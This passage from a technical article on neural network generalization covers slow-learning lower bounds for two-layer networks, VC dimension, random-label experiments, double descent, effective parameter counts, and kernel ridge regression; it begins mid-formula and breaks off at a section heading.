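$$|a|\,(|w|_1+|b|)\le\sqrt{d+1}\,|a|\sqrt{|w|^2+b^2}\le\frac{\sqrt{d+1}}2\,\big(a^2+|w|^2+b^2\big).$$

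Averaging over the neurons bounds the Barron norm by $2.8N$ in dimension 30 and $7.9N$ in dimension 250. After time $t$, the norm is therefore at most a constant times $t$.

### Lipschitz functions that need large weights

The remaining step is to find a Lipschitz function that no network of moderate Barron norm approximates well. E and Wojtowytsch obtain it from a *scale-separation lemma*. If averages over $n$ points converge to the true average much faster for one class of functions than for another, then functions of moderate norm in the fast class must approximate some functions in the slow class badly. The worst error of an average over $n$ random points is of order $\kappa n^{-1/2}$ for functions with Barron norm at most $\kappa$, and of order $n^{-1/d}$ for functions with Lipschitz constant 1.

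To see how the lemma works, let $D_n(g)$ be the average of $g$ over the cube minus its average over $n$ points. Choose the points so that $|D_n(f)|\le C\kappa n^{-1/2}$ for every $f$ of Barron norm at most $\kappa$. For the same points, there is a function $\varphi_n$ with Lipschitz constant 1 and $D_n(\varphi_n)\ge c\,n^{-1/d}$. The distance to the nearest of the points is such a function. If $f$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $\varphi_n$ everywhere, then replacing $\varphi_n$ with $f$ changes each of the two averages by at most $\varepsilon$, so

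$$c\,n^{-1/d}\le D_n(\varphi_n)\le 2\varepsilon+C\kappa\,n^{-1/2}.$$

We choose $n$ so that the last term is half of the left-hand side, which means $\kappa=\frac{c}{2C}\,n^{1/2-1/d}$. This leaves $\varepsilon\ge\frac c4\,n^{-1/d}$, a lower bound proportional to $\kappa^{-2/(d-2)}$.

The $n$ points here appear only in the proof, where $n$ is chosen to suit $\kappa$. They are unrelated to the training set, so the theorem holds for every training set, however large.

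With 4,000 points in the 250-dimensional cube from $-1$ to 1, the nearest-point function has $D_n\approx11.2$. For a network of Barron norm 25, the safer version of the Barron bound allows at most about 5.6. The other 5.6 must come from the approximation error, so the network differs from the nearest-point function by at least 2.8 somewhere in the cube.

The population risk is a mean squared error, which does not depend on the values at any finite set of points. E and Wojtowytsch therefore average over small balls around the points, with radius proportional to $n^{-1/d}$. If the balls were much smaller, a network could match the target's averages on them with almost no increase in mean squared error. If they were much larger, the averages could become too accurate for Lipschitz functions, and the two classes would no longer differ enough.

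The other problem is that $\varphi_n$ changes with $\kappa$, but training has a single target. To get one target, E and Wojtowytsch add up badly approximable functions for larger and larger $n$, with coefficients $\pm1/q_k$ where $q_k=2^{k^k}$. The first three coefficients have size 1/2, 1/16 and about 1/134,000,000. They choose each sign so that the earlier terms do not cancel the new one, and the later terms are too small to matter.

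The three steps together prove the theorem. After time $t$, the Barron norm is at most a constant times $t$, so the root-mean-square error is at least of order $t^{-2/(d-2)}$ at the scales for which the target was built. The risk is half the square of this error.

### From the exponent to training time

If the risk falls like $t^{-\gamma}$, cutting it tenfold multiplies the time needed by $10^{1/\gamma}$. In dimension 30, the exponent $4/(d-2)$ is $1/7$, so the factor is $10^7$. In dimension 250, the exponent is $1/62$ and the factor is $10^{62}$. For the Barron target in the experiment, whose risk fell at least as fast as $t^{-1.5}$, the factor was at most about 4.6.

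The rate may be even lower. If the risk falls steadily like $t^{-\gamma}$, the inequality for $\sqrt N$ limits $N$ to order $t^{1-\gamma}$ instead of $t$. If the target were also hard to approximate at every Barron norm, not just selected ones, the exponent could be at most $4/(d+2)$, and the factors would be $10^8$ and $10^{63}$.

Gradient flow can be this slow even on a convex function of one variable. Wojtowytsch and E give the example of $x^{-\alpha}$ for $x>0$, which has no minimum because it approaches zero only as $x$ goes to infinity. Along the flow its value falls like $t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+2)}$. For $\alpha=0.1$ this is $t^{-1/21}$, so a tenfold reduction takes $10^{21}$ times as long. A target outside the Barron class creates a similar situation, because the network can approach it only by letting its weights grow without limit.

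### Smoother targets, other activations and deeper networks

Many Lipschitz functions are very irregular, so one might hope that smooth targets escape the problem. Na and Yang show that a fixed number of derivatives is not enough. For targets with $r$ continuous derivatives, where $r<d/2$, they replace the exponent with

$$\frac{4r}{d-2r}.$$

The proof needs a smooth substitute for the nearest-point function. It takes a Lipschitz function that vanishes near the $n$ points and smooths it by repeated local averaging, so that it still vanishes on a small ball around each point. The smoothed function's average over the cube is at least of order $n^{-r/d}$, and replacing $1/d$ with $r/d$ in the argument above gives the new exponent. The proof also requires a stronger version of the lemma that produces a single target, because E and Wojtowytsch's version would only have covered $r<d/4$.

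| Continuous derivatives $r$ | Tenfold cut in risk, $d=30$ | Tenfold cut in risk, $d=250$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^7$ times as long | $10^{62}$ times as long |
| 2 | about 1,800 times | about $6\times10^{30}$ times |
| 5 | 10 times | $10^{12}$ times |
| 10 | 1.8 times | about 560,000 times |

Five derivatives are enough to make the limit mild in 30 dimensions, but even ten leave it severe in 250. Every function with more than $d/2+1$ derivatives is a Barron function, so the limit disappears, but in 250 dimensions this requires at least 127 derivatives.

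Na and Yang also allow activations that become steeper as their input grows. If the Lipschitz constant on $[-x,x]$ grows like $x^\delta$, the exponent becomes $(4+2\delta)r/(d-2r)$. For the activation $z^2$, where $\delta=1$, cutting the error tenfold for $r=1$ in dimension 30 still takes about 46,000 times as long. In this version of the result, the difficult target may depend on the network's width.

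More layers may not remove the obstacle either. In *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks* (2020), E and Wojtowytsch define a similar norm for networks of any fixed depth and prove that it grows at most polynomially under a natural gradient flow. Their work on scale separation shows that deeper networks of bounded norm approximate the worst Lipschitz functions at the same rate, $\kappa^{-2/(d-2)}$, as two-layer networks. Together these results suggest that the exponent for deeper networks also shrinks like $1/d$, with a larger constant. A particular target can still become easy with enough layers, as the coordinate maximum does.

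### One target, learned quickly and slowly

The side experiment with a random feature model, which trains only its outer weights $a_i$, shows how much the speed of learning depends on the model. Wojtowytsch and E compared it with a network that trains all its weights, using the same target for both, the single neuron $\sigma(x_1)$. Both models had 1,500 neurons and started from Gaussian weights.

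The fully trained network's risk fell roughly like $t^{-2}$ with little dependence on dimension, and the network seemed to do slightly better in high dimension. The random feature model slowed markedly as the dimension grew. Empirical and population risk stayed close, so the paper does not attribute the network's better results in high dimension to overfitting. The small gap also makes overfitting an unlikely cause of the random feature model's slowness.

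The difference arises because a network that trains its inner weights can turn its neurons towards the first coordinate axis, while a random feature model keeps its initial directions, few of which point that way. Of 1,500 random directions, the one closest to the axis is typically about 55 degrees away in dimension 30 and about 78 degrees away in dimension 250. Even with infinitely many neurons, the model has to concentrate very large outer weights on the small fraction of directions near the axis. This takes a long time because the mean square of the outer weights has the same growth limit as $N$.

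E and Wojtowytsch use their scale-separation method to prove a similar result for random feature models. For some Barron function, the root-mean-square error of the best random feature model of norm $\kappa$ falls no faster than about $\kappa^{-4/(d-7)}$. Some Barron functions are therefore hard to approximate with random feature models, just as some Lipschitz functions are hard to approximate with two-layer networks.

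Both models had the same target, so its complexity alone cannot explain the slow learning. Learning speed depends on how large a given model's weights must become to represent the target.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a difficult target exists but does not identify one. Nobody has proved that the coordinate maxima in the main experiment are as hard as the worst Lipschitz function, although the network did learn them more slowly as the dimension grew. E and Wojtowytsch list finding an explicit example as an open problem, and Na and Yang still listed it as one in 2026.

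Because the theorem is stated with an upper limit, it guarantees a high risk only along some sequence of times, not at all times. In the construction above, the Barron norms at which the target is provably hard to approximate are proportional to $q_k^{k-1}$, which is 16 for $k=2$, about $10^{16}$ for $k=3$ and about $10^{231}$ for $k=4$. Between these values, the theorem allows the risk to drop quickly. The theorem also doesn't specify the constant in front of the rate, so it can't predict the risk after a realistic amount of training. The evidence for slow learning there comes from the experiments.

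The theorem is also limited to two-layer networks with mean-field scaling, squared loss and inputs distributed uniformly on the cube. Under the usual scaling without the factor $1/m$, common starting weights give the network a Barron norm of order $\sqrt m$. A wide network can then fit its training points with hardly any change in its weights, so slow growth of the weights does not prevent a low training error. Na and Yang leave open whether accelerated methods, such as gradient descent with momentum, could avoid the slow rate.

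Recent results are more encouraging for targets that a network can represent. *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* (Chizat, Colombo and colleagues, 2026) proves an explicit polynomial rate of convergence for infinitely wide ReLU networks, assuming that a smooth distribution of weights represents the target and that training starts close enough to that distribution. Previously, even convergence without a rate was an open problem in this setting.

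The standard bound on the difference between a network trained on $n$ points and an infinitely wide one trained on the population risk grows exponentially with training time. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) removes this growth, under regularity conditions, when the excess risk of the infinitely wide network falls faster than $t^{-2}$. The numbers of neurons, training points and steps needed to reach a risk of $\epsilon$ then grow only polynomially in $d/\epsilon$. A slowly learned target does not meet this condition, so the theorem cannot rule out a gap between training and test error opening later in training.

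Glasgow and Bruna trained a ReLU network with 32,768 neurons on targets that depend only on the first coordinate. Their theorem requires the integral of the square root of the risk over time to stay finite. In dimension 128, this integral levelled off for all four degrees of smoothness they tried, though at a higher value for rougher targets. In dimension 2, it did not level off for the roughest target. High dimension by itself therefore need not make learning slow. However, ReLU falls outside the theorem's assumptions, and Glasgow and Bruna note that the risk falls more slowly than $t^{-2}$ on many real tasks.

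### Slow learning in the curves

When learning is slow, the training and test curves lie close together, both are high, and on ordinary axes they can look flat. Doubling the training time lowers the risk by 9% if it falls like $t^{-1/7}$, but by only 1.1% if it falls like $t^{-1/62}$. For a risk near 1, a test set of 1,000 points gives an error bar of about 0.09, so the 9% fall is barely detectable and the 1.1% fall is undetectable.

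Logarithmic axes make the decline easier to see, because a risk of the form $R(t) = Ct^{-\gamma}$ becomes a straight line with slope $-\gamma$. Wojtowytsch and E instead plot $-\log R(t)/\log t$, which was lower in higher dimensions for the coordinate maxima. For a risk of this form, their quantity differs from $\gamma$ by $\log C/\log t$, which vanishes very slowly, so the local slope of the line is a better estimate of $\gamma$.

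A flat stretch can also come from learning in stages. In *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks*, Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026) study an infinitely wide network that trains directly on the population risk, so there is no sample to overfit, and a target that depends on a single direction of the input. They prove that when the second layer trains much faster than the first, the network learns the target's constant and linear parts at separate, sharply defined times. Between such times, the risk may hardly change.

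Conversely, many sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve. In *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025), the network learns each direction of the target in a sharp transition, at a time that depends on the strength of that direction, but the total risk falls smoothly.

The size of the weights also helps distinguish slow learning from overfitting. The inequality for $\sqrt N$ implies that the weights can grow substantially only if the training risk falls substantially, which explains why the Barron norm rose only slowly for the coordinate maxima. A norm that rises slowly while both risks fall slowly suggests slow learning. If the norm rises quickly, the training error must be falling quickly too, and if the test error does not fall as well, the network is probably overfitting.

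Treating slow learning as overfitting can make the result worse. Early stopping ends training while the training and population risks are both still falling. A strong penalty on the weights keeps the Barron norm bounded. If the target lies outside the Barron class, the population risk then can't fall below some positive value, even with more data or training.

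## Counting parameters against data points

Wojtowytsch and E's other explanation for the gap is the growing number of trainable parameters. It is based on the old rule that a model with more parameters than data points will overfit. The rule works well for least squares without regularization, but many neural networks are exceptions.

### Where the rule holds

Least squares fits the labels with a weighted sum of $p$ features. If $p\ge n$, there are at least as many unknown weights as equations, so an exact fit normally exists for any labels, including pure noise. The trouble starts before that point. Suppose the features are independent standard Gaussian variables, the target is a linear function of them, and the labels carry noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For $p<n-1$, the expected values are

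$$\text{training error}=\sigma^2\Big(1-\frac pn\Big),\qquad \text{excess risk}=\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}.$$

With 40 points, increasing the number of features from 20 to 38 reduces the training error from 50% to 5% of the noise variance, but increases the excess risk from about 1 to 38 times the noise variance.

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, derived a similar rule for networks of threshold units, which output one of two values. Suppose a network with $W$ weights and $N$ units misclassifies at most a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of its training examples. If there are at least about $(W/\varepsilon)\log(N/\varepsilon)$ examples, up to a constant, it will very probably misclassify at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new ones. Without the constant and the logarithm, 90% accuracy takes ten examples per weight, a rule of thumb that they credit to Widrow.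 For the network of Wojtowytsch and E, which predicts numbers instead of classes, this rule of thumb would require 480,000 points in dimension 30 and 3.8 million in dimension 250.

Baum and Haussler also proved a converse for networks with one hidden layer. With fewer than about $W/\varepsilon$ examples, every learning algorithm has a fixed chance of failing on some distributions, though far fewer examples may be enough on others.

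### VC dimension

These results depend on how many patterns of labels a network can produce. A class of two-valued functions *shatters* a set of points if it contains a function for every way of labelling the points with plus and minus. The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane can produce all eight labellings of the corners of a triangle, but they cannot produce all sixteen labellings of any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

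When a network outputs a number, the sign of that number serves as the label. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers lies between constant multiples of $WL\log(W/L)$ and $WL\log W$. Deeper networks can therefore shatter more points with the same number of parameters. For the two-layer network with 1,500 neurons, the paper's explicit upper bound is about 1.7 million in dimension 30 and 13 million in dimension 250.

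A lower bound follows from a slicing construction that Baum and Haussler describe for threshold units. The construction also works for ReLU neurons, for example with 20,000 random points in dimension 30 and any labels.

1. Take the points with the rarer label, at most 10,000, and divide them into groups of 30.
2. Put a hyperplane through each group. For random points, it almost surely misses all the other training points.
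3. Build a tent function from three neurons, as in the one-dimensional example at the beginning, with its ridge along the hyperplane. If the tent is narrow enough, it equals 1 on the group and 0 at every other training point.
4. Add up the tents and subtract 1/2 with one more neuron. The sum is positive exactly at the points with the rarer label. If that label is minus, reverse the sign of the output.

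This takes 334 groups and 1,003 neurons, while 4,000 points in dimension 250 take 8 groups and 25 neurons. With all 1,500 neurons, the construction shatters about 30,000 points in dimension 30 and 250,000 in dimension 250, so the network can shatter each of the four training sets in the experiment.

The error bar for a list of $K$ functions is $\sqrt{\ln(2K/\delta)/(2n)}$. On $n$ points, a class with VC dimension $V<n$ produces at most $(en/V)^V$ patterns. If we treat these patterns as the list, the error bar is roughly $\sqrt{V\ln(en/V)/(2n)}$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. If $V\ge n$, all $2^n$ patterns can occur and the error bar stays near $\sqrt{\ln 2/2}\approx0.59$. Guessing between two equally common labels gives an error rate of 0.5, so the bound then guarantees nothing, but this is not evidence that the network will overfit. A rigorous proof also has to count patterns on points outside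 the sample, which makes the constants larger.

### The size of the weights

The tents in the slicing construction have to be narrow. A tent of half-width $0.001$ has sides of slope 1,000, which a network with small weights cannot produce. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, formalized this kind of observation by proving that for a classifier with small weights and a small squared error on the training set, the size of the weights, rather than their number, determines how well it generalizes.

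The theorem replaces shattering with a stricter condition. A class *$\gamma$-shatters* a set of points if each point has a reference value such that, for every way of labelling the points plus or minus, some function in the class lies at least $\gamma$ above the reference value at each plus point and at least $\gamma$ below it at each minus point. The size of the largest such set is the *fat-shattering dimension* at scale $\gamma$. With high probability, the error rate on new inputs is at most the fraction of training points that the network gets wrong or classifies with an output smaller than $\gamma$ in absolute value, plus a term of order $\sqrt{D/n}$ up to logarithms, where $D$ is the fat-shattering dimension at scale $\gamma/16$.

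For two-layer networks of bounded, smooth units with bounded inputs and weights, $D$ depends on those bounds, on $\gamma$ and on the logarithm of the input dimension. It does not depend on the number of units, so it can be finite even when the class has infinite VC dimension. The Barron bound on the gap likewise contains the norm $Q$ and $\ln(2d)$ but not $m$.

The theorem gives a weak numerical guarantee. With 4,000 training points and the explicit constants in Bartlett's conference paper, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, the added term exceeds 1 once $D$ reaches 9. The theorem was valuable because it showed that having more weights than examples need not be harmful, and because it gave a reason for weight decay and early stopping, which both keep weights small.

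### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested the old rule by replacing the labels of a standard image set with random ones, so that nothing in an image helped to predict its label. Standard networks still fitted the training set perfectly, with the same learning rates and other settings as for the true labels. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the test error rose with the share of random labels and approached 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

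A network has the same number of parameters and the same VC dimension whether it is trained on true or random labels. The gap between its training and test error is small with true labels and about 90 percentage points with random ones, so no measure of the architecture alone can predict the gap. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses this result to argue against a common defence of the classical theory, that training reaches only a small, simple part of what the network can represent. If that were true, training error on random labels would have stayed high.

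This argument does not rule out measures that depend on the trained weights, because fitting random labels may require larger weights than fitting true ones. It also does not rule out measures of the data. In *Overfitting has a limitation*, Suzuki and Wang (2025) bound the gap without reference to the model, for bounded losses and training methods that ignore the order of the examples. Their bound uses the Rényi entropy of the data distribution, which is $\ln N$ for a uniform distribution over $N$ possible data points, and it requires a sample size on the order of the exponential of that entropy. Random labels raise the entropy, which loosens the bound.

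This bound has no practical use for inputs spread over a cube. Even if each coordinate could take only two values, the exponential of the entropy would be $2^{30}$ (about a billion) in dimension 30 and about $10^{75}$ in dimension 250.

### Past the point of exact fit

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named a pattern in test error *double descent*. As a model grows, its test error falls and then rises, as in the textbook curve, until the model is large enough to fit every training point. The error then falls again as the model grows further. The pattern was already known. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, dates it to 1989 work by Opper and colleagues, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) also cites a 1989 paper on fitting by the pseudo-inverse, the method used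 in the following example.

Suppose every input has the form $(1,u,v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, and the true value is always 1. The training set has two points:

- $(1,\,0,\,1)$ with label 1.2, which contains an error of 0.2;
- $(1,\,0.1,\,-1)$ with label 1.0.

We fit the labels with the first feature only, then with two features, then with all three. With three features, infinitely many choices of weights fit both labels, and we take the one with the smallest sum of squares, the *minimum-norm* solution. Gradient descent from zero converges to this solution.

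| Features | Weights | Training error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.2, −2 | 0 | 4.04 |
| 3 | 1.10, 0.05, 0.10 | 0 | 0.022 |

With one feature, the best weight is the average label. With two, fitting both labels exactly requires a slope of $-2$ in $u$, because the labels differ by $-0.2$ while $u$ differs by only 0.1. A new input typically has $u$ near 1 or $-1$, so the prediction is off by about 2. The third feature differs by 2 between the training points, so a weight of about 0.1 on it accounts for nearly all of the difference in labels. The model still fits the wrong label exactly, but its error on other inputs is about 180 times smaller.

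The two values of $u$ lie close together by design here. When the number of features equals the number of points, however, a random sample usually has some combination of features that barely varies between the points, and fitting the noise along it takes large weights. Further features make such a combination less likely. For the Gaussian features above and $p>n+1$, the noise contributes

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}$$

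to the expected excess risk. With 40 points, this is 40 times the noise variance at $p=42$, about equal to it at $p=80$ and 11% of it at $p=400$.

A model can still be poor after its test error falls from the peak. If the true weights are spread evenly over the features, the minimum-norm solution misses a share $1-n/p$ of the signal, which is half at $p=80$ and 90% at $p=400$. In the three-feature example, the solution keeps the signal because the signal lies in the first feature, which both training points share.

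Regularization removes the peak. If we add a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared weights to the sum of squared errors, the weights in the two-feature model become 1.05 and $-0.05$, and its excess risk drops from 4.04 to 0.0045.

Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, found the same in a practical problem, reconstructing sea surface temperatures at 44,219 locations from up to 200 sensors. They described each map by 100 patterns and tried all sixteen combinations of four design choices, including whether to add measurement noise and whether to regularize. The error could spike when the number of sensors was close to the number of patterns, but only without regularization.

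In their analysis, a spike occurs only when there are small eigenvalues and an error for them to amplify. Either measurement noise or the part of the temperature map that the 100 patterns leave out is enough. The labels in Wojtowytsch and E's experiment had no noise, but the part of the coordinate maxima that a network with moderate weights cannot represent could be amplified in the same way, although nobody has shown that it is.

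### Counting effective parameters

If the raw count is misleading, one can try to count only the parameters that matter. *Effective dimensionality* does this with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. If its eigenvalues are $\lambda_i$, then

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}$$

for a chosen constant $\alpha>0$. An eigenvalue far above $\alpha$ adds almost 1 to the sum and one far below adds almost 0, so the sum is roughly the number of directions in which the data fix the parameters. Wilson reports that in the image classifier ResNet-18, it rises until the network fits the training data and then falls along with the test loss as the layers get wider.

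Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, use a different count. In least squares, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, $\hat f(x)=\sum_i s_i(x)\,y_i$. The same holds for decision trees and nearest-neighbour averages. For any $N$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, they define the effective number of parameters as

$$\frac nN\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i(x_j)^2 .$$

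For ordinary least squares with $p<n$, evaluated on the training inputs, the effective number of parameters is $p$. For an average over the $k$ nearest neighbours, it is $n/k$. If the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the average variance it causes in the predictions is $\sigma^2/n$ times the effective number of parameters, so this number measures how much label noise affects the predictions.

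We can compute both measures for the three models above, taking $\alpha=0.1$ and half the sum of squared errors as the loss.

| Features | Excess risk | Effective dimensionality | Effective parameters, training inputs | Effective parameters, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.04 | 1.00 | 2 | 402 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 1.90 | 2 | 2.0 |

Only the last column follows the excess risk. On the training inputs, a model that fits exactly returns each point's own label, so the count stays at $n$. Effective dimensionality rises where the error falls. Curth and colleagues make this objection in general, noting that in linear regression the Hessian-based measure does not decrease once $p>n$. This is because adding a feature of fixed scale can only raise the nonzero eigenvalues. Wilson shows a linear model in which effective dimensionality does fall after the peak, presumably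 because that calculation scales the features or chooses the matrix differently.

Curth and colleagues also re-examined Belkin and colleagues' experiments with methods other than neural networks, using 10,000 training images of handwritten digits. In the decision tree experiment, the model grows first by adding leaves to a single tree and then, when that tree can grow no further, by averaging over more trees. Each kind of growth on its own gives a test error curve with one descent, and the second descent begins where the model switches from adding leaves to adding trees. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak in test error by switching earlier.

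A similar hidden change occurs in linear regression at $p=n$. Past this point, the minimum-norm solution is the same as fitting $n$ weights to $n$ combinations of the features, which are chosen without using the labels. More features improve these combinations but do not add fitted weights. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number of parameters, measured on new inputs, the double descent curve became U-shaped. They did not extend the analysis to neural networks, whose predictions have no such simple form.

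### Two positions from 2025

Wilson calls parameter counting a poor proxy for complexity and argues that older theory already covers double descent and the random-label results. He says a model can be arbitrarily flexible if it is biased toward simple solutions among those that fit. His example is a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. On three regression problems, it did at least as well as a quadratic and an unpenalized degree-15 polynomial at every sample size he tried.

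The formal version extends the error bar for a list of functions. Before seeing the data, give each possible function $h$ a probability $P(h)$. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ satisfies

$$R(h)\le\hat R_n(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

If shorter descriptions get higher probability, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is about 0.69 times the number of bits needed to store the trained network, so a large network that compresses well gets a good guarantee. Wilson cites such a bound that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%. But guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 with 95% confidence requires a description of at most about 110 bits with 4,000 points, or 570 bits with 20,000, and the network in the example has at least 48,000 parameters.

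Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, also reject the raw parameter count, but they doubt that double descent needs explaining for its own sake. They note that it generally does not appear when researchers scale up language or vision models, probably because ordinary training includes enough regularization to remove the peak. They value double descent mainly as a test for broader theories.

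The two papers differ most on what makes a good explanation. Wilson presents the match between effective dimensionality and test error as part of the explanation of double descent. Jeffares and van der Schaar warn that such a match is easy to find after the fact. As a parody, they rounded the parameters of trained networks and counted the primes among them, and this count also tracked the test error. Their warning applies to the effective parameter count too, which they helped devise. But that count also gives the variance that label noise causes, so the case for it doesn't rest only on a matching curve. For neural networks, effective dimensionality has no comparably direct link to the gap between training and test error.

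Jeffares and van der Schaar list stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random part of the data, among the sources of regularization that suppress the peak. Wilson thinks its randomness plays no major role in generalization, citing experiments in which gradient descent on the full training set did nearly as well. Both can be right, since other forms of regularization can also remove the peak. Wojtowytsch and E trained their networks by full gradient descent with no penalty on the weights, so the networks had neither source of regularization.

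### The ratio in the four runs

The four runs have the following ratios.

| $d$ | $n$ | Parameters | Parameters per data point | Appreciable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20,000 | 48,000 | 2.4 | No |
| 30 | 4,000 | 48,000 | 12 | No |
| 250 | 20,000 | 378,000 | 19 | No |
| 250 | 4,000 | 378,000 | 95 | Yes, for the coordinate maxima |

All four networks have more parameters than data points, but only one shows the gap between training and test error. The old rule that the gap appears once parameters outnumber data points is therefore wrong for three of the four. It also fails in Wojtowytsch and E's side experiment with a single-neuron target. There, the fully trained network had more parameters than its 10,000 training points in every dimension above four but showed no appreciable gap.

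The ratio works better as a ranking, because the run with the gap has by far the highest ratio. But this only weakly supports the parameter explanation, because any quantity that rises with dimension and falls with sample size would also rank that run first. The lower bounds on the Wasserstein distance rank all four runs in the same order as the ratio does. The Barron bound swaps the two middle runs, but neither showed an appreciable gap, so the results don't show which order is right.

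Double descent makes the ratio of parameters to data points even harder to interpret. With 4,000 points in 250 dimensions, the parameter count passes the number of points at 16 neurons, and the network had 1,500. If test error followed a double descent curve as the width grew, this network would be far beyond the peak, where adding neurons lowers test error. Only runs with different widths at the same $d$ and $n$ could show whether test error follows such a curve.

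The parameter count also describes only what a network could fit. With 20,000 points in 250 dimensions, the slicing construction needs just 121 neurons to give the training points any pattern of signs. But the training error for the coordinate maxima fell only slowly when gradient descent trained 1,500 neurons.

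## How many samples a given dimension demands

For kernel methods and for networks whose weights barely move during training, the number of coefficients in a polynomial of a given degree is the count that best predicts test error. A polynomial of degree at most $k$ in $d$ variables has $\binom{d+k}{k}$ coefficients, or roughly $d^k/k!$ when $d$ is large.

| Degree at most | Coefficients, $d=30$ | Coefficients, $d=250$ |
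|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 251 |
| 2 | 496 | 31,626 |
| 3 | 5,456 | 2,667,126 |

As $n$ grows, such methods learn a target in steps. They learn its degree-$k$ part only once $n$ passes the corresponding count, and between consecutive counts more data hardly helps.

### Kernel ridge regression and the parts of a target

*Kernel ridge regression* predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training points:

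$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i K(x,x_i),\qquad \alpha=(K_n+\lambda I)^{-1}y .$$

Here $K_n$ is the matrix of similarities between the training points, $y$ is the list of labels, and $\lambda\ge0$ sets the strength of a penalty on the size of $\hat f$ in the kernel's function space. With $\lambda=0$ the predictor interpolates.

A network whose weights stay near their starting values $\theta_0$ is almost a linear function of the change in its weights:

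$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+(\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x).$$

Training then amounts to linear regression on the features $\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)$. The inner product of these features at two inputs is the *neural tangent kernel*. Gaussian starting weights are distributed equally in all directions, so for inputs of equal length the kernel of a wide network depends only on the angle between them. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) point out in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* that this is true of fully connected networks of any depth, so extra layers make little difference in this regime.

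Any target splits into a sum $f^*=f_0+f_1+f_2+\dots$, where $f_k$ is a polynomial of degree $k$ that is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. The variances of the parts add up to the variance of the target. For example, if a coordinate $x_1$ is uniform between $-1$ and 1, $x_1^3$ has the linear part $0.6x_1$ and the cubic part $x_1^3-0.6x_1$. The linear part accounts for 84% of the variance.

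Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved the step pattern for inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere. If $n$ is well above $d^{k-1}$ and well below $d^k$, the excess risk of kernel ridge regression with a small enough $\lambda$ is close to

$$\mathbb E f_k^2+\mathbb E f_{k+1}^2+\dots$$

The method learns every part of the target of degree below $k$ and nothing else. No other method based on a rotation-invariant kernel can do better. The theorem holds for each individual target, whereas most earlier results described only the worst target in a class.

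### Why the other parts fit without being learned

The proof splits the kernel matrix by degree, $K_n=K_{\text{low}}+K_{\text{high}}$, where $K_{\text{low}}$ collects the degrees below $k$. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.06 for $d=250$. In the degree-$k$ part of the matrix, the entries for two different points therefore have a size of about $d^{-k/2}$, while each point's similarity to itself stays constant. As long as $n$ is far below $d^k$, the small entries are too weak even together to matter, so $K_{\text{high}}$ is nearly a multiple $\gamma I$ of the identity matrix. This gives

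$$\alpha\approx\big(K_{\text{low}}+(\lambda+\gamma)I\big)^{-1}y .$$

These are the weights of a ridge regression that uses only polynomials of degree below $k$, with a larger penalty, $\lambda+\gamma$. The regression has far fewer coefficients than data points, so it recovers the low-degree part of the target. The rest acts like noise in the labels.

At the training point $x_i$, the high-degree part of the kernel adds $\gamma\alpha_i$ to the prediction. For $\lambda=0$, this equals the error that the low-degree fit leaves at that point, so the training error is zero. At a new input, the high-degree similarities to the training points are tiny, so the added term nearly vanishes. The predictor is a low-degree polynomial with a narrow spike at each training point. Without label noise, the gap between population risk and training error then equals the variance of the unlearned parts.

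A rotation-invariant kernel can't do better because it treats all polynomials of the same degree alike. Its prediction combines the $n$ functions $K(\cdot,x_i)$, while the polynomials of degree $k$ have about $d^k/k!$ independent directions, so the $n$ functions can capture only about a fraction $n\,k!/d^k$ of the degree-$k$ part.

### Peaks at the steps

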